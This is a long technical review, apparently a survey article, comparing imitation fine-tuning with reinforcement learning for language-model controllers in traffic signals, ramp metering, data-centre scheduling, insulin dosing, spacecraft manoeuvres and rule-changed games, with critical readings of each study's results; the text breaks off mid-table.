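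Traffic-R1 has also run on real streets. For six weeks, ten junctions in a Chinese city alternated weekly between human operators and a system that includes Traffic-R1. In routine traffic, a separate model in this system forecasts the next day's flow, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and human experts approve it. In the evening peak, average queues were 9.3 per cent shorter under the whole system than under manual control, and maximum queues were 4.4 per cent shorter.

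### A critic that controls traffic worse than its student

DGLight's critic is CoLight, an earlier version of the network that LLMLight used as its critic. Yu trained it on Hangzhou 1 and froze it. For each prompt, the language model writes four replies, the critic scores the phase in each, and GRPO compares the scores. Unlike LLMLight's ranking loss, GRPO uses the size of the gap between two phases' scores as well as their order.

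The language model starts from LLMLight's Llama3-8B checkpoint, which may already have been through LLMLight's own refinement. GRPO added very little to it:

| Traffic | Starting model | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 277.38 s | 275.92 s | −0.5% |
| Jinan 2 | 270.14 s | 269.68 s | −0.2% |
| Jinan 3 | 262.67 s | 262.16 s | −0.2% |
| Hangzhou 1 | 316.12 s | 316.59 s | +0.1% |
| Hangzhou 2 | 333.95 s | 333.14 s | −0.2% |

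Yu notes that the gains came on traffic the critic had not trained on, and takes this as a sign that the model learned to reason about traffic in general. The evidence for that is weak, because the differences are so small that the pattern could easily be chance.

A better explanation for the small effect is that the starting model was already a better controller than the critic, CoLight. Journeys are 0.8 to 2.7 per cent longer under CoLight than under the starting model on all five traffic sets. Learning to follow CoLight perfectly would probably have made the model worse.

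Two details of the training may also have reduced the benefit. The simulator carries out whichever of the model's four replies the critic scores highest, so the model is trained on situations that follow the best of four choices, probably with fewer jams than it would cause by acting on a single reply. The listed settings give a malformed reply a reward of 0. The critic's reward is −0.25 times the queue length, so an accurate critic scores every real phase at zero or below, and a malformed reply would score at least as high as any of them. The starting model presumably wrote too few malformed replies for this to do much damage.

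Yu also tried replacing the critic with short simulations of three or six decisions, which scored the junctions jointly. Both versions were slightly slower than the starting model on every traffic set.

### Why rewards based on queues are unstable

OracleTSC has no imitation stage, so it shows what reinforcement learning can do with an untuned model. Jacob and colleagues trained it at one junction at a time. It made a decision every ten seconds and received a separate reward for each one.

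The first reward tried was minus the queue length. This depends mostly on how many cars have arrived, which the signal can't control. If rush hour lengthens every queue, the best available phase may receive a lower reward than a bad phase did ten minutes earlier. A good baseline would correct for this, but the model has to learn one. Without any baseline, average journeys under a model with 0.6 billion weights grew steadily longer, from 440 seconds in the first training episode to 717 in the fourth.

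OracleTSC instead rewards the fall in the queue, subtracts a hurdle $H$, and adds a bonus for consistent answers:

$$R = (\text{queue}_{t-1} - \text{queue}_t) - H + w\,p$$

With a hurdle of 3 and no bonus, a phase that shortens the queue by 2 gets a reward of −1, and one that shortens it by 5 gets a reward of 2. Subtracting the hurdle from every reward doesn't change which phase has the highest reward, but it matters early in training, when PPO's learned baseline is still inaccurate and every small improvement would otherwise look like a success.

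The bonus addresses a different problem, which is that the untuned model often picks different phases when asked about the same traffic twice. The model writes eight replies to each prompt. If $c_k$ of them choose phase $k$, and the junction carries out phase $j$, then

$$p = \frac{e^{c_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose five replies choose the phase that the junction uses, three choose another, and none choose the remaining six. With $\tau = 1$, $p$ is 0.85. As $\tau$ approaches 0, $p$ approaches 1 for the most popular phase and 0 for every other phase. The model gets the bonus only when the queue falls by more than the hurdle, since otherwise it could earn it by confidently repeating a bad choice.

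For Llama3-8B at a junction in Hangzhou, Jacob and colleagues report:

| Reward used in training | Average journey |
|---|---|
| No training | 594.9 s |
| Fall in queue | 391.1 s |
| Fall in queue, with bonus | 204.0 s |
| Fall in queue, with hurdle | 174.8 s |
| Fall in queue, with both | 146.9 s |

The last figure, a 75 per cent cut, is the best of three training runs. The other two gave 173.2 and 243.5 seconds, and the three average 188 seconds, which is slower than the single run with only the hurdle. So there is no good evidence that the bonus helps once the hurdle is in place. All three runs beat 391.1 seconds, which suggests that the two changes together are useful. The method is also sensitive to its settings. For the smallest model, raising the hurdle from 3.5 to 3.7 cut the average journey from 498 to 204 seconds, though luck may explain as much of the difference as the hurdle does.

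Three older networks without a language model averaged between 104 and 117 seconds at the same junction. Jacob and colleagues aim to build a controller that can also explain its choices, and they do not claim to beat such networks.

Another test moved trained models between junctions with different phases. The Hangzhou junction has eight phases, and a junction in Cologne has four different ones that include U-turns. Training in Hangzhou cut journey times in Cologne from 74.0 to 61.3 seconds, about 60 per cent of the improvement from training in Cologne itself. Training in Cologne cut journey times in Hangzhou from 594.9 to 517.5 seconds, only 17 per cent of the improvement from local training. Maxpressure, which needs no training, beat the transferred model in both cities. Some of what the model learned carries over to unfamiliar phases, but with only two junctions it is hard to say what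 determines how much.

### Choosing training data with a critic and a debate

CuraLight chooses which phase gets the green light and how long it lasts. A reinforcement-learning agent explores networks of mixed junctions and proposes a phase and a duration. A GPT model receives this proposal in its prompt and makes its own decision. Gemma 3 12B then learns by imitating the decisions that score well.

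In the second stage, a critic removes the clearly inferior options. A separate language model argues for each remaining option, and another compares the arguments and scores them. Guo and colleagues combine these scores with the critic's to give each of the model's decisions a priority. The model imitates decisions with positive priorities in proportion to their weight, and an *unlikelihood* loss makes those with negative priorities less likely.

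The usual form of that loss is $-\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the bad output. It penalizes the bad output less as that output becomes rarer, which avoids the runaway effect that negative rewards can have in REG-TSC's loss. The rule that gives a negative priority to any action the panel hasn't reviewed seems risky, because if the critic wrongly removes a good option, training will discourage it.

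CuraLight has an imitation-only comparison on mixed junctions, for Hangzhou 2:

| Version | Average journey | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 315.42 s | 165.25 s |
| Imitation only | 275.35 s | 136.98 s |
| Both stages | 262.14 s | 118.80 s |

Refinement shortened journeys by 4.8 per cent and waits by 13.3 per cent, and accounted for a quarter of the total saving in travel time. REG-TSC's refinement shortened journeys by more on both of its Hangzhou datasets, but it followed a much weaker imitation stage.

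Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of training. The model's prompt includes the panel's comparison of the options, and Guo and colleagues list reducing the debate's computation for real-time use as future work. This suggests that the panel also runs while the controller is operating. If it ran during this test, part of the 13-second gain could come from the panel's advice on each decision rather than from training.

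The reinforcement-learning agent raises a similar question, because its proposals also appear in the prompt and the paper gives no result for the agent controlling the lights alone. GPT-5-mini, with no traffic training, came within a second of CuraLight on two of the five main traffic sets, and was 36 seconds better on Jinan 2 and 81 seconds worse on Jinan 3.

### Scoring a decision by what follows it

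OracleTSC's reward covers only what happens up to the next decision, and DGLight uses a critic to estimate later effects. He et al. instead run the simulation further ahead. Their system manages eight on-ramps of an expressway in Changchun. Every three minutes, Qwen3-8B sets how readily each ramp holds cars back, and a simple rule opens and closes the ramps minute by minute.

Holding cars on a ramp can look bad at first, because fewer of them get through. But if it prevents a jam where the ramp joins the expressway, more cars may get through over the next ten minutes. To capture this, training works as follows:

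1. Save the state of the simulator and have the model propose eight decisions.
2. Restart the simulator from that state for each decision, with the same future traffic, and apply the decision for three minutes.
3. Let a frozen copy of the current model make the next three decisions, so that each simulation covers 12 minutes.
4. Count the cars that leave the expressway in that time, and use the counts as rewards in GRPO.

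Since the starting point and the arriving traffic are identical, differences between the rewards come almost entirely from the first decision and its consequences. There is no critic to introduce errors. However, the scores depend on how good the current model is, so a decision that helps only with a clever follow-up will score badly until the model has learned that follow-up.

He and colleagues varied how far ahead the simulations ran. The table gives the average number of cars leaving the expressway in three hours, over five training runs:

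| Time covered by the reward | Cars | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 16,319 | – |
| 3 minutes, four times as many starting points | 16,403 | 0.5% |
| 6 minutes | 16,512 | 1.2% |
| 12 minutes | 16,625 | 1.9% |
| 24 minutes | 16,664 | 2.1% |

The control in the second row uses as much simulation as the 12-minute version but applies it to more starting points, and produces only about a quarter of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from looking further ahead, not from extra computing. The extra gain at 24 minutes is smaller than the variation between runs.

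This experiment isolates one feature of refinement, but it doesn't compare refinement with imitation. The untuned model managed 15,271 cars, so ordinary GRPO with a three-minute reward had already added 1,048. Some of that gain may come from better formatting. The untuned model gave unusable replies in 4.7 per cent of decisions, compared with 0.03 per cent after training, and He and colleagues think these replies explain most of its 322-car shortfall against a conventional rule. A few hundred demonstrations might also have fixed the formatting.

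### Leaving a trained controller in charge

Another way to handle rare conditions is to keep a conventional controller for everyday traffic and let a language model override it when something unusual happens. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *ReasonLight*. They argue that a reinforcement-learning controller with a fixed list of inputs cannot respond to events missing from its training, even when a roadside camera shows them clearly. For example, a lane counter records a school bus as one more vehicle. ReasonLight handles such events with a multimodal model, which can process images as well as text. Some of the same researchers had earlier combined a reinforcement-learning controller with a vision-language model in *VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

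The everyday controller does not need retraining, so its ordinary performance is preserved as long as the override does not interfere unnecessarily. That is hard to achieve when incidents are rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 decisions involve a real incident, and the multimodal model steps in for 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others. It will make about 4.5 justified interventions and 20 unjustified ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unnecessary override does. It may be worth delaying an ordinary queue by half a minute to be sure of clearing a path for an ambulance.

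Zou and colleagues compared Traffic-R1 with LA-Light, an earlier system that they class as this kind of assistant. With a 72-billion-weight language model, LA-Light handled 82 per cent of the written incidents correctly, close to Traffic-R1's 85 per cent. In simulated traffic with 5 per cent emergency vehicles, those vehicles took an average of 234 seconds under LA-Light, 216 under Traffic-R1 and 286 under Advanced-CoLight alone. An assistant may therefore provide much of the benefit without refining the language model, though it needs a far larger one. Zou and colleagues also object to the delay and cost of consulting it.

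### What varied training can do without language

In December 2024, before any of the five systems in the first table, TransferLight trained a network with no language model on randomised road layouts. If training includes many unusual junctions, they are no longer rare for the controller. Randomising the layouts directly remedies covariate shift and needs no demonstrations or written reasoning, but it can't help with an event that the network's inputs don't describe, such as a marathon.

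UniTSA is a reinforcement-learning network that describes each junction with a matrix so that it can handle different layouts. In CuraLight's paper, it beat Maxpressure, LLMLight and Traffic-R1 on all five main traffic sets. CuraLight was 6 to 13 per cent faster than UniTSA on four of them and 14 per cent slower on the fifth. When Guo and colleagues trained both on Hangzhou 2 and moved them to Yizhuang's 177 junctions, CuraLight's journeys were 11 per cent shorter than UniTSA's on the lighter traffic set. But CuraLight had a reinforcement-learning agent supplying proposals, so its lead may not come from the language model.

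He and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They trained a network without language on the same scenarios, gave it equivalent information in numerical form, and let it choose among the same settings for the ramps. The table shows the number of cars leaving the expressway:

| Test conditions | Network without language | Language model, 3-minute reward | Language model, 12-minute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
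| Familiar demand patterns | 16,843 | 16,861 | 17,044 |
| New demand patterns | 16,118 | 16,328 | 16,618 |
| Noisier demand and worse forecasts | 15,435 | 15,767 | 16,215 |

With the 12-minute reward, the language model's lead over the network grows from 1.2 per cent in familiar conditions to 3.1 per cent with new demand patterns and 5.1 per cent in noisy conditions. With the 3-minute reward, the two are level in familiar conditions, but the language model is still 2.2 per cent ahead in noisy ones. This is the best evidence among these systems that a language model adds something that training on the same scenarios does not. It is not conclusive, because the network was trained with PPO and the language model with GRPO, and this difference could explain part of the gap.

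The test also doesn't show whether a language model helps with unfamiliar layouts, because it always uses the same eight ramps. Researchers could train a refined language model, its imitation-only version and a network like TransferLight on the same random layouts, then test all three on junction shapes that none of them had trained on.

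## Data centres, insulin dosing and spacecraft: copying numerical controllers

Many control problems already have a good teacher that works only in numbers, such as a solver that computes the best torque or a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The teacher can label as many situations as its simulator can produce, and on simple problems it is close to optimal. Imitation without refinement should therefore be most likely to suffice on problems like these.

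### Sending computing jobs to cleaner power

A company with data centres in several countries can cut its carbon emissions by running jobs where electricity is clean or delaying them until it is. In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Sustainable Control of Geo-Distributed Datacenters by Distilling Numerical Experts into Adaptive LLM*, Guillen-Perez, Ramesh Babu and colleagues trained a controller for this problem with PPO and copied it into language models, without refining the copies.

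The expert consists of a *manager*, which chooses the site for each batch of new jobs, and a *worker* at each site, which decides whether to start the next job or hold it back. The reward rises with completed jobs and falls with carbon emissions, missed service deadlines and long waits. Training the expert took about 48 hours on one GPU. The expert then controlled a simulated network with sites in Germany, Chile and California, and a program wrote the expert's decisions out as text. Fine-tuning a language model on this text took about an hour.

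The table gives daily averages for the three sites over a simulated month. The rule in the first row sends every job to the site with the cleanest electricity. The examples are a few solved cases that the researchers put in the prompt.

| Controller | Carbon | Energy cost | Deadlines missed | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest-site rule | 24,637 kg | $10,131 | 1.33% | 112 min |
| Expert | 22,912 kg | $8,974 | 1.56% | 1,095 min |
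| Untuned Qwen, with examples | 23,599 kg | $9,243 | 1.45% | 887 min |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 22,110 kg | $8,660 | 1.62% | 1,149 min |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, with examples | 22,511 kg | $8,817 | 1.15% | 355 min |

The fine-tuned model reproduced the expert's main weakness along with its strengths. One job waited more than 18 hours under the expert, and one waited 19 hours under the fine-tuned model. Adding examples to the prompt cut the longest delay to about six hours, which is still three times the longest delay under the cleanest-site rule. It also reduced the missed deadlines but increased carbon emissions by 1.8 per cent.

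Guillen-Perez and colleagues suggest that copying, combined with the language model's general knowledge, smooths out the expert's extreme behaviour. Their own results are evidence against this, because the fine-tuned model without examples had the same general knowledge and had learned from the same record, yet its longest delay was worse than the expert's. The improvement must have come from the examples, although they helped the untuned model much less. The researchers do not describe how they chose the examples. If most of them show jobs starting promptly, the prompt was changing the model's policy rather than helping it copy the expert's.

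Adding examples to the prompt, with no further training, removed most of a serious fault in the copied policy. This matters for studies of refinement, because if the researchers had added a round of GRPO at the same time, they might have attributed the improvement to GRPO.

### Why text can describe a larger network

The expert cannot run on a network of five sites, because its trained neural network has no weights for the extra inputs and no outputs for the extra destinations. The manager takes in 12 numbers about the new jobs and the time of day, plus five about each site. Its input therefore has 12 + 5*N* numbers for *N* sites, which is 27 for three sites, 37 for five and 62 for ten.

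Adding two sites to the network adds two lines to the prompt, each giving a site's spare capacity and the carbon intensity of its electricity. The reply lists one destination for each site's new jobs, so it grows from three numbers to five. No demonstration from the three-site network sent a job to site 4 or 5, so the model has to apply the comparison it learned to the new lines. It probably relies on its ordinary language training to do so. The prompt also helps because it includes the instruction to favour low carbon intensity while respecting each site's capacity.

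Numerical controllers can have this flexibility too. The expert's own worker reads 33 numbers about its own site, so it would run with any number of sites. *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025) describes the same team's simulator, whose scheduler receives a different number of waiting jobs every 15 minutes and outputs a separate decision for each. A small neural network could similarly handle a varying number of sites by scoring them one at a time with the same weights. The copying study does not include such a network or retrain the expert for five or ten sites. It therefore shows that text removes a limit of this particular expert, but not that a language model schedules larger groups of sites better than a suitable numerical controller would.

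### Whether the advantage grows with size

The paper claims that the copy's advantage over the cleanest-site rule grows as the network gets larger. The figures for the fine-tuned Qwen model with examples only partly support this:

| Sites | Carbon saved | Energy cost saved | Deadlines missed, rule → copy | Longest delay, rule → copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6% | 13.0% | 1.33% → 1.15% | 112 → 355 min |
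| 5 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 1.48% → 1.08% | 554 → 399 min |
| 10 | 5.1% | 8.4% | 1.95% → 1.19% | 727 → 424 min |

The daily saving grows from 2,126 to 6,689 kilograms, but only because a larger network emits more. The saving shrinks as a share of emissions. The advantage in missed deadlines grows from 0.18 to 0.76 percentage points, and the copy's longest delay goes from longer than the rule's to shorter.

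Almost all of that change comes from the rule getting worse. Its rate of missed deadlines rises by 0.62 points between three sites and ten, while the copy's rises by 0.04. The rule sends all new work to the cleanest site, which can become overloaded as the network grows. If each site brings in enough work to fill 20 per cent of one data centre, the total would need 60 per cent of the cleanest site's capacity with three sites, 100 per cent with five and 200 per cent with ten. A rule that chose the cleanest site *with spare capacity* would avoid the worst of this and be a fairer comparison.

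Even so, the copy's own service barely changed on networks more than three times as large as the one in its demonstrations, which is a real achievement. The copy handled this change in the task's structure without refinement, and none of LLMLight's tests included a change of that kind. It is less clear how much of this result is due to imitation. At three sites, the untuned model with examples achieved about half of the carbon saving. Guillen-Perez and colleagues did not test the untuned model on the larger networks, and they did not test the fine-tuned model without examples.

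Text also made it possible to change the goal. In another test, on three sites, the researchers instructed the model to minimise energy cost and send no jobs to California. The daily cost fell from $8,817 to $7,671, within 1 per cent of the expert's result after at least another 48 hours of GPU time for retraining. A program could enforce the California ban on a numerical controller without retraining, by removing that option. The new cost target is harder to add, because it changes which of the remaining options is best.

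The language model takes about 250 milliseconds per decision, compared with 20 for the expert, and needs 18 gigabytes of GPU memory. Neither matters much in a data centre where the controller makes a decision every 15 minutes.

### Insulin doses from a language model

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A pump can deliver a slow background supply, called *basal* insulin, and extra doses, called *boluses*, for meals and high readings. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and *time in range* is the percentage of time a patient's glucose is within those limits.

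*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes LLM-T1D, a system that copies a numerical dosing policy into Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. This policy is a network trained with PPO and two additions from an earlier algorithm, G2P2C. The first trains the network to predict the patient's next glucose reading. The second uses these predictions to simulate the next half hour several times and adjusts the policy towards doses that turn out well.

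The expert's reward after each five-minute step depends on the new glucose reading $g$:

$$R = \begin{cases} -15{,}000 & \text{if } g \le 39 \\ 10\,(100 - \text{risk}(g)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\left[1.509\left((\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\right)\right]^2$$

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL. Low glucose becomes dangerous faster than high glucose, so the risk is about 22 at both 50 and 250, although 50 is only 20 below the target range and 250 is 70 above it. A reading of 39 or less carries a far larger penalty. Measured against a perfect reading, it equals the total penalty for almost six hours at 50.

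Once the expert is trained, a program turns each situation into a structured prompt with the current glucose, its recent history, a description such as "rising rapidly", and the amount of insulin still active in the body. The language model learns to reply with the expert's dose and also writes an explanation for the patient. As with the data centres, there is no refinement stage.

The tests used a simulator with ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, who ate 180 grams of carbohydrate a day. A failure is a glucose level below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. Sarkar reports:

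| | Standard therapy | "Expert" | Qwen copy | Llama copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, time in range | 69.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Adults, failures | 0.35% | 2.79% | 1.70% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents, time in range | 70.2% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Adolescents, failures | 0% | 4.93% | 1.60% | 1.48% |

The reported figures are not reliable evidence of what copying did. They show both copies outperforming the expert, and the Llama copy also outperforming standard therapy in adults. But the results table cites earlier work on G2P2C as the source of its data, and the figures in the "expert" column are the published ones for ordinary PPO, which lacks the prediction and planning steps that Sarkar's expert is supposed to have. The Llama copy's figures for adolescents match the published G2P2C results to two decimal places, in both the average and the spread between patients. For adults they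 are close, at 73.50 per cent in range compared with 72.69 for G2P2C. The apparent gain from copying may therefore be the known gain of G2P2C over PPO. If the expert really was as good as G2P2C, the Llama copy roughly matched it.

The differences between patients would matter even if the figures were sound. With the Llama copy, adults' glucose is in range for 9 percentage points more of the day than adolescents', and the spread within each age group is 9 to 13 points. Adolescents do worse with the copy than under standard therapy, mainly because their glucose stays too high after meals. More demonstrations from the same expert would not fix this, because the expert has the same weakness.

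Refinement might not fix it either. The expert already came from reinforcement learning in a simulator, so a second round would start from a policy that had been through much the same process. Part of the shortfall may come from missing information. Standard therapy includes a carbohydrate estimate 20 minutes before each meal, and the table lists the other controllers as having no information about meals. No reward can teach a controller to see a meal that the patient has not yet eaten. (Some of the sample prompts do include the time since the last meal, so it is not certain what the copies knew.)

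### What the safety layer takes over

The language model in LLM-T1D never controls the pump directly. Its proposed dose first goes through a set of fixed rules:

- If the dose would take the patient's active insulin above a personal limit, the program reduces it to fit.
- If glucose is near or below about 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the program blocks every bolus and allows only basal insulin.
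- If the dose contradicts the model's own explanation, such as a large bolus with the words "glucose is falling rapidly", the program discards it, returns to a preset basal rate and alerts a person.

So the safety rules, not the copied policy, choose the dose at the most dangerous moments, which makes the failure rates hard to interpret. Sarkar attributes the copies' lower failure rate to the language model itself, theorising that writing doses as text smooths out extreme commands. But the safety layer removes extreme doses by design and could produce the same result. Sarkar lists the rate of safety interventions among the things analysed but gives no figure for it, and does not state whether the expert had the same protection. Running the expert through the same rules would settle which explanation is right.

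A layer like this also limits what the model could learn from refinement. Suppose the limit allows another 0.5 units, and the model's four replies propose 0.8, 1.5, 2 and 4 units. The pump delivers 0.5 units each time, so all four replies earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, even though 4 units is a far worse suggestion than 0.8. Subtracting a penalty for the size of each correction would make the rewards differ.

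The rules can withhold insulin but not add it, so they cannot correct the high readings that keep adolescents out of range. By limiting active insulin, they could even prolong some periods of high glucose.

### Reinforcement learning and unfamiliar patients

LLM-T1D was not refined, but another study gives some idea of how well reinforcement learning works for patients outside the training set. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks on one virtual patient from each age group and tested them on nine others. They compared eight algorithms meant to keep a policy within safety limits. With seven of them, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients. The eighth had little room to fall, because it kept even its training patient in range only 37 per cent of the time.

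These networks were trained on their own decisions, with rewards and explicit safety limits, and they still did worse on patients who respond differently to insulin. Training on a single patient is an extreme case, and training on a varied group would probably have helped. The result suggests that fine-tuning a language model on one simulated patient would do little to prepare it for another.

Kwon and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection that need no retraining. One, a shield with fixed rules, often made control worse. It gave large doses when glucose was high, which sometimes made glucose too low, and then recommended food, which made it too high again. LLM-T1D's rules are less likely to start this cycle because they never add a bolus.

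The other shield predicts how each likely action would affect the patient's glucose and steers the policy away from actions that look unsafe. It adapts to a new patient by fitting a few weights to that patient's recent readings. To keep glucose at 70 mg/dL or above, it treats any action with a predicted low point under 80 as unsafe. An action that passes this test will meet that target if the prediction is no more than 10 mg/dL too high. If predictions are that accurate 95 per cent of the time, each action that passes is safe with at least 95 per cent probability over the forecast period.

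That guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are, and an unannounced meal can make them less accurate. The shield makes unsafe actions less likely but does not rule them out. In type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight algorithms and made almost no difference for the other two. It chooses among the actions that the policy already favours, so it cannot help if none of them are good.

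### Four spacecraft and motion problems

In their spacecraft study, Jain and Linares trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, first by imitation and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They used four problems of increasing difficulty.

The *double integrator* is an object that slides without friction, and the controller has to bring it to rest at a target by pushing it. The *Van der Pol oscillator* follows the equation

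$$\ddot{x} - \mu(1 - x^2)\dot{x} + x = u$$

where $x$ is position and $u$ the controller's force. When $x$ is between −1 and 1, the middle term feeds energy into the motion, and outside that range it takes energy out, so the object swings for ever unless the controller stops it. In *orbit raising*, the controller chooses the direction of a spacecraft's thrust to move it to a higher orbit. *Detumbling* means stopping a tumbling spacecraft, where rotation about two of the axes changes the rotation about the third.

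The demonstrations come from numerical solvers. Those for the double integrator come from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a formula that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. Those for the oscillator come from sequential quadratic programming, which improves a trial solution by solving a series of simpler problems. Those for detumbling come from a solver that finds a path between a given start and end. The paper does not name the solver for orbit raising. Each problem has 2,000 starting states, 200 of them for evaluation.

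| Problem | Reward during GRPO | Average final error after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | near 0 → 10 to 12 | 0.054 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | about −50 → just above 0 | 0.039 |
| Orbit raising | near 0 → about 300 | not reported |
| Detumbling | −80 to −60 → −20 to 0 | 0.034 rad/s |

The final controllers clearly work on the three problems for which errors are reported. If a spacecraft's starting spin about each axis is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1 rad/s, its total spin averages about 0.96 rad/s, so the detumbling model removes roughly 96 per cent of it.

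Orbit raising is harder to judge because the target in a sample reply doesn't match the results. The model's explanation gives a target energy that corresponds to a circular orbit of radius 1.5 units, but the flights in the paper end at radii between 1.7 and 1.9. The paper does not explain the difference.

### What GRPO added to the spacecraft model

Jain and Linares required each imitation-only model to reach a basic standard before GRPO, with more than 95 per cent of its replies in the right format, but they published no control errors or other measure of how well these models controlled anything.

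The rewards offer an indirect comparison, since GRPO starts from the imitation-only model. They rise on all four problems. However, the reward is a weighted sum of several scores, and the weights change during training. For the first 200 steps, most of the weight is on correct formatting. It then shifts towards good control, and the weights change again at step 400. The same reply can therefore earn quite different rewards at steps 50 and 450. For the oscillator and orbit raising, the sharpest improvement begins at around step 200, when the weights first change. Some of the rise is probably real learning, but the curves don't show how much. Scoring both models on the 200 evaluation states with one fixed reward would measure the improvement.

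If GRPO did help, the mix of demonstrations may explain why. Only 40 per cent are optimal solutions. Another 30 per cent save energy or time but do worse on something else, 20 per cent are deliberately imperfect, and 10 per cent show recoveries from difficult states. A model that copied them faithfully would reproduce the weaker solutions too. GRPO is well suited to shifting the balance towards the optimal ones. With the factor of 10 used earlier to illustrate reweighting, their share of the model's output would rise from 40 to 87 per cent. But training on the optimal solutions alone could have had a similar effect, so the comparison should include a second imitation-only model trained that way.

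Compounding errors cannot be the reason, because the model plans a whole manoeuvre in one reply. It never receives the results of its first few commands, so its own mistakes never lead to an unfamiliar prompt. This also means it cannot correct a mistake halfway through.

The study also does not test varied conditions. The starting states for the demonstrations, GRPO and evaluation all come from the same range. Every detumbling problem uses the same spacecraft, although the prompt states its inertia and the researchers could easily have varied it. A model trained on only one inertia value may have learned to ignore it.

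Jain and Linares train a separate controller for each of the four problems. The base model and training procedure stay the same, but each problem gets its own fine-tuned LoRA weights, prompt and reward. The study therefore shows that one training method works on several problems, but not that a single policy can handle them all. Jain and Linares leave training a single model for several systems to future work.

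### When imitation alone is enough

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers* (Zucchelli, Wu, Linares and colleagues, 2025), had already trained one model on two space problems using only imitation. It fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Unlike the later model, this one observes the state again before every command, so its errors can build up.

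The first problem is an object on a spring that swings more and more widely if left alone. The teacher is again an LQR. The table shows how much higher the copy's total cost was than the teacher's, so 0% means they did equally well. The last column is for starting points far outside the range of the demonstrations.

| Demonstrated runs | Familiar starting points | Distant starting points |
|---|---|---|
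| 1 | 1,117% | 1,598% |
| 3 | 59% | 498% |
| 30 | 0% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 2% |

Thirty runs were enough, and refinement would have had almost nothing to improve. The teacher's rule simply multiplies the position by one number and the velocity by another, then adds the results to get the force. The same two numbers work in all three directions, which are identical and do not affect one another. A copy that has learned those numbers can use them at any distance from the target. Its small errors also do little harm, because every demonstration shows how to return to the centre.

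Moving a spacecraft between orbits is harder, because the best thrust is no longer a simple multiple of the state. Zucchelli and colleagues noticed that their demonstrations all converged near the destination, so a small error late in the flight would take the copy into states the demonstrations didn't cover. They therefore started half of the 1,600 demonstrations from points slightly off the normal route. This gives some of the benefit of DAgger without running the copy first.

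The 7-billion-weight copy reached the target in all 100 tests, while the numerical optimiser it imitated succeeded in 83. When the researchers shifted the starting points away from those in training, the copy failed once and the optimiser 17 times. The copy could be more reliable than the optimiser because it was trained only on the optimiser's successful runs. However, the copy was less precise, and the optimiser might have failed less often with a better first guess. Both language models also handled shifted starting points better than a conventional neural network trained on the same number of runs.

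The copy was less successful at landing, where the best thrust mostly switches between its minimum and maximum, so small errors can destabilise the descent. It kept within the thrust limits for most of the flight but did worse near the end, where few demonstrations showed how to recover from a disturbance.

A single model trained on both landing and orbit transfer did almost as well as separate models. On orbit transfer, its errors and costs were within 2 per cent of the specialist's. Its landings were about as accurate on average, but its best landings were less accurate. One policy can therefore handle two quite different tasks without refinement, at least when it is trained on demonstrations of both.

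Imitation seems to be enough when the teacher performs well in the conditions that matter and its demonstrations include recoveries from the errors a copy is likely to make. New conditions need not be a problem if they require the same judgement, as when a larger network of data centres still requires a comparison of carbon intensity and spare capacity. Landing does not quite meet these requirements, but a solver can produce more demonstrations of the final seconds on demand, which would be worth trying before reinforcement learning. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when the teacher itself performs badly and a simulator can reward something better. For example, the copy of the expert that kept jobs waiting for 18 hours had the same delay, and a reward with a heavier penalty for long waits would directly discourage it.

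## Card games, Sokoban and street navigation when the rules change

In a game, researchers can change one rule and leave the rest of the task alone. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used such rule changes in two games to compare imitation fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with reinforcement learning (RL). Later papers tested how much of the result depends on the demonstrations and on when imitation stops.

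### Changing what a king is worth

In *GeneralPoints*, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but count as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt states the rule each time.

Suppose the cards are an ace, a three, a king and a six. If the king is worth 10, one answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. If the king is worth 13, that equation is wrong because the hand has no 10. Replacing the 10 with 13 gives 33, so the model needs a different solution, such as 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 = 24. A model that fails may still be counting the king as 10, or it may be counting it as 13 but unable to do the new arithmetic.

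The second game, *V-IRL*, uses real street views. The model follows written directions such as "turn right to face north" and chooses an action at each point. In training it names turns by compass direction, but in the altered version it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". Both games also have a version that replaces some of the text with images.

### More imitation or reinforcement learning

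Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model with 11 billion weights, some imitation training. They then continued in two ways from the same starting model, one with more imitation and the other with PPO. Both used only the familiar rule, so any improvement on the altered rule is a side effect. The table shows success on the altered rules:

| Task | Starting model | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
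|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
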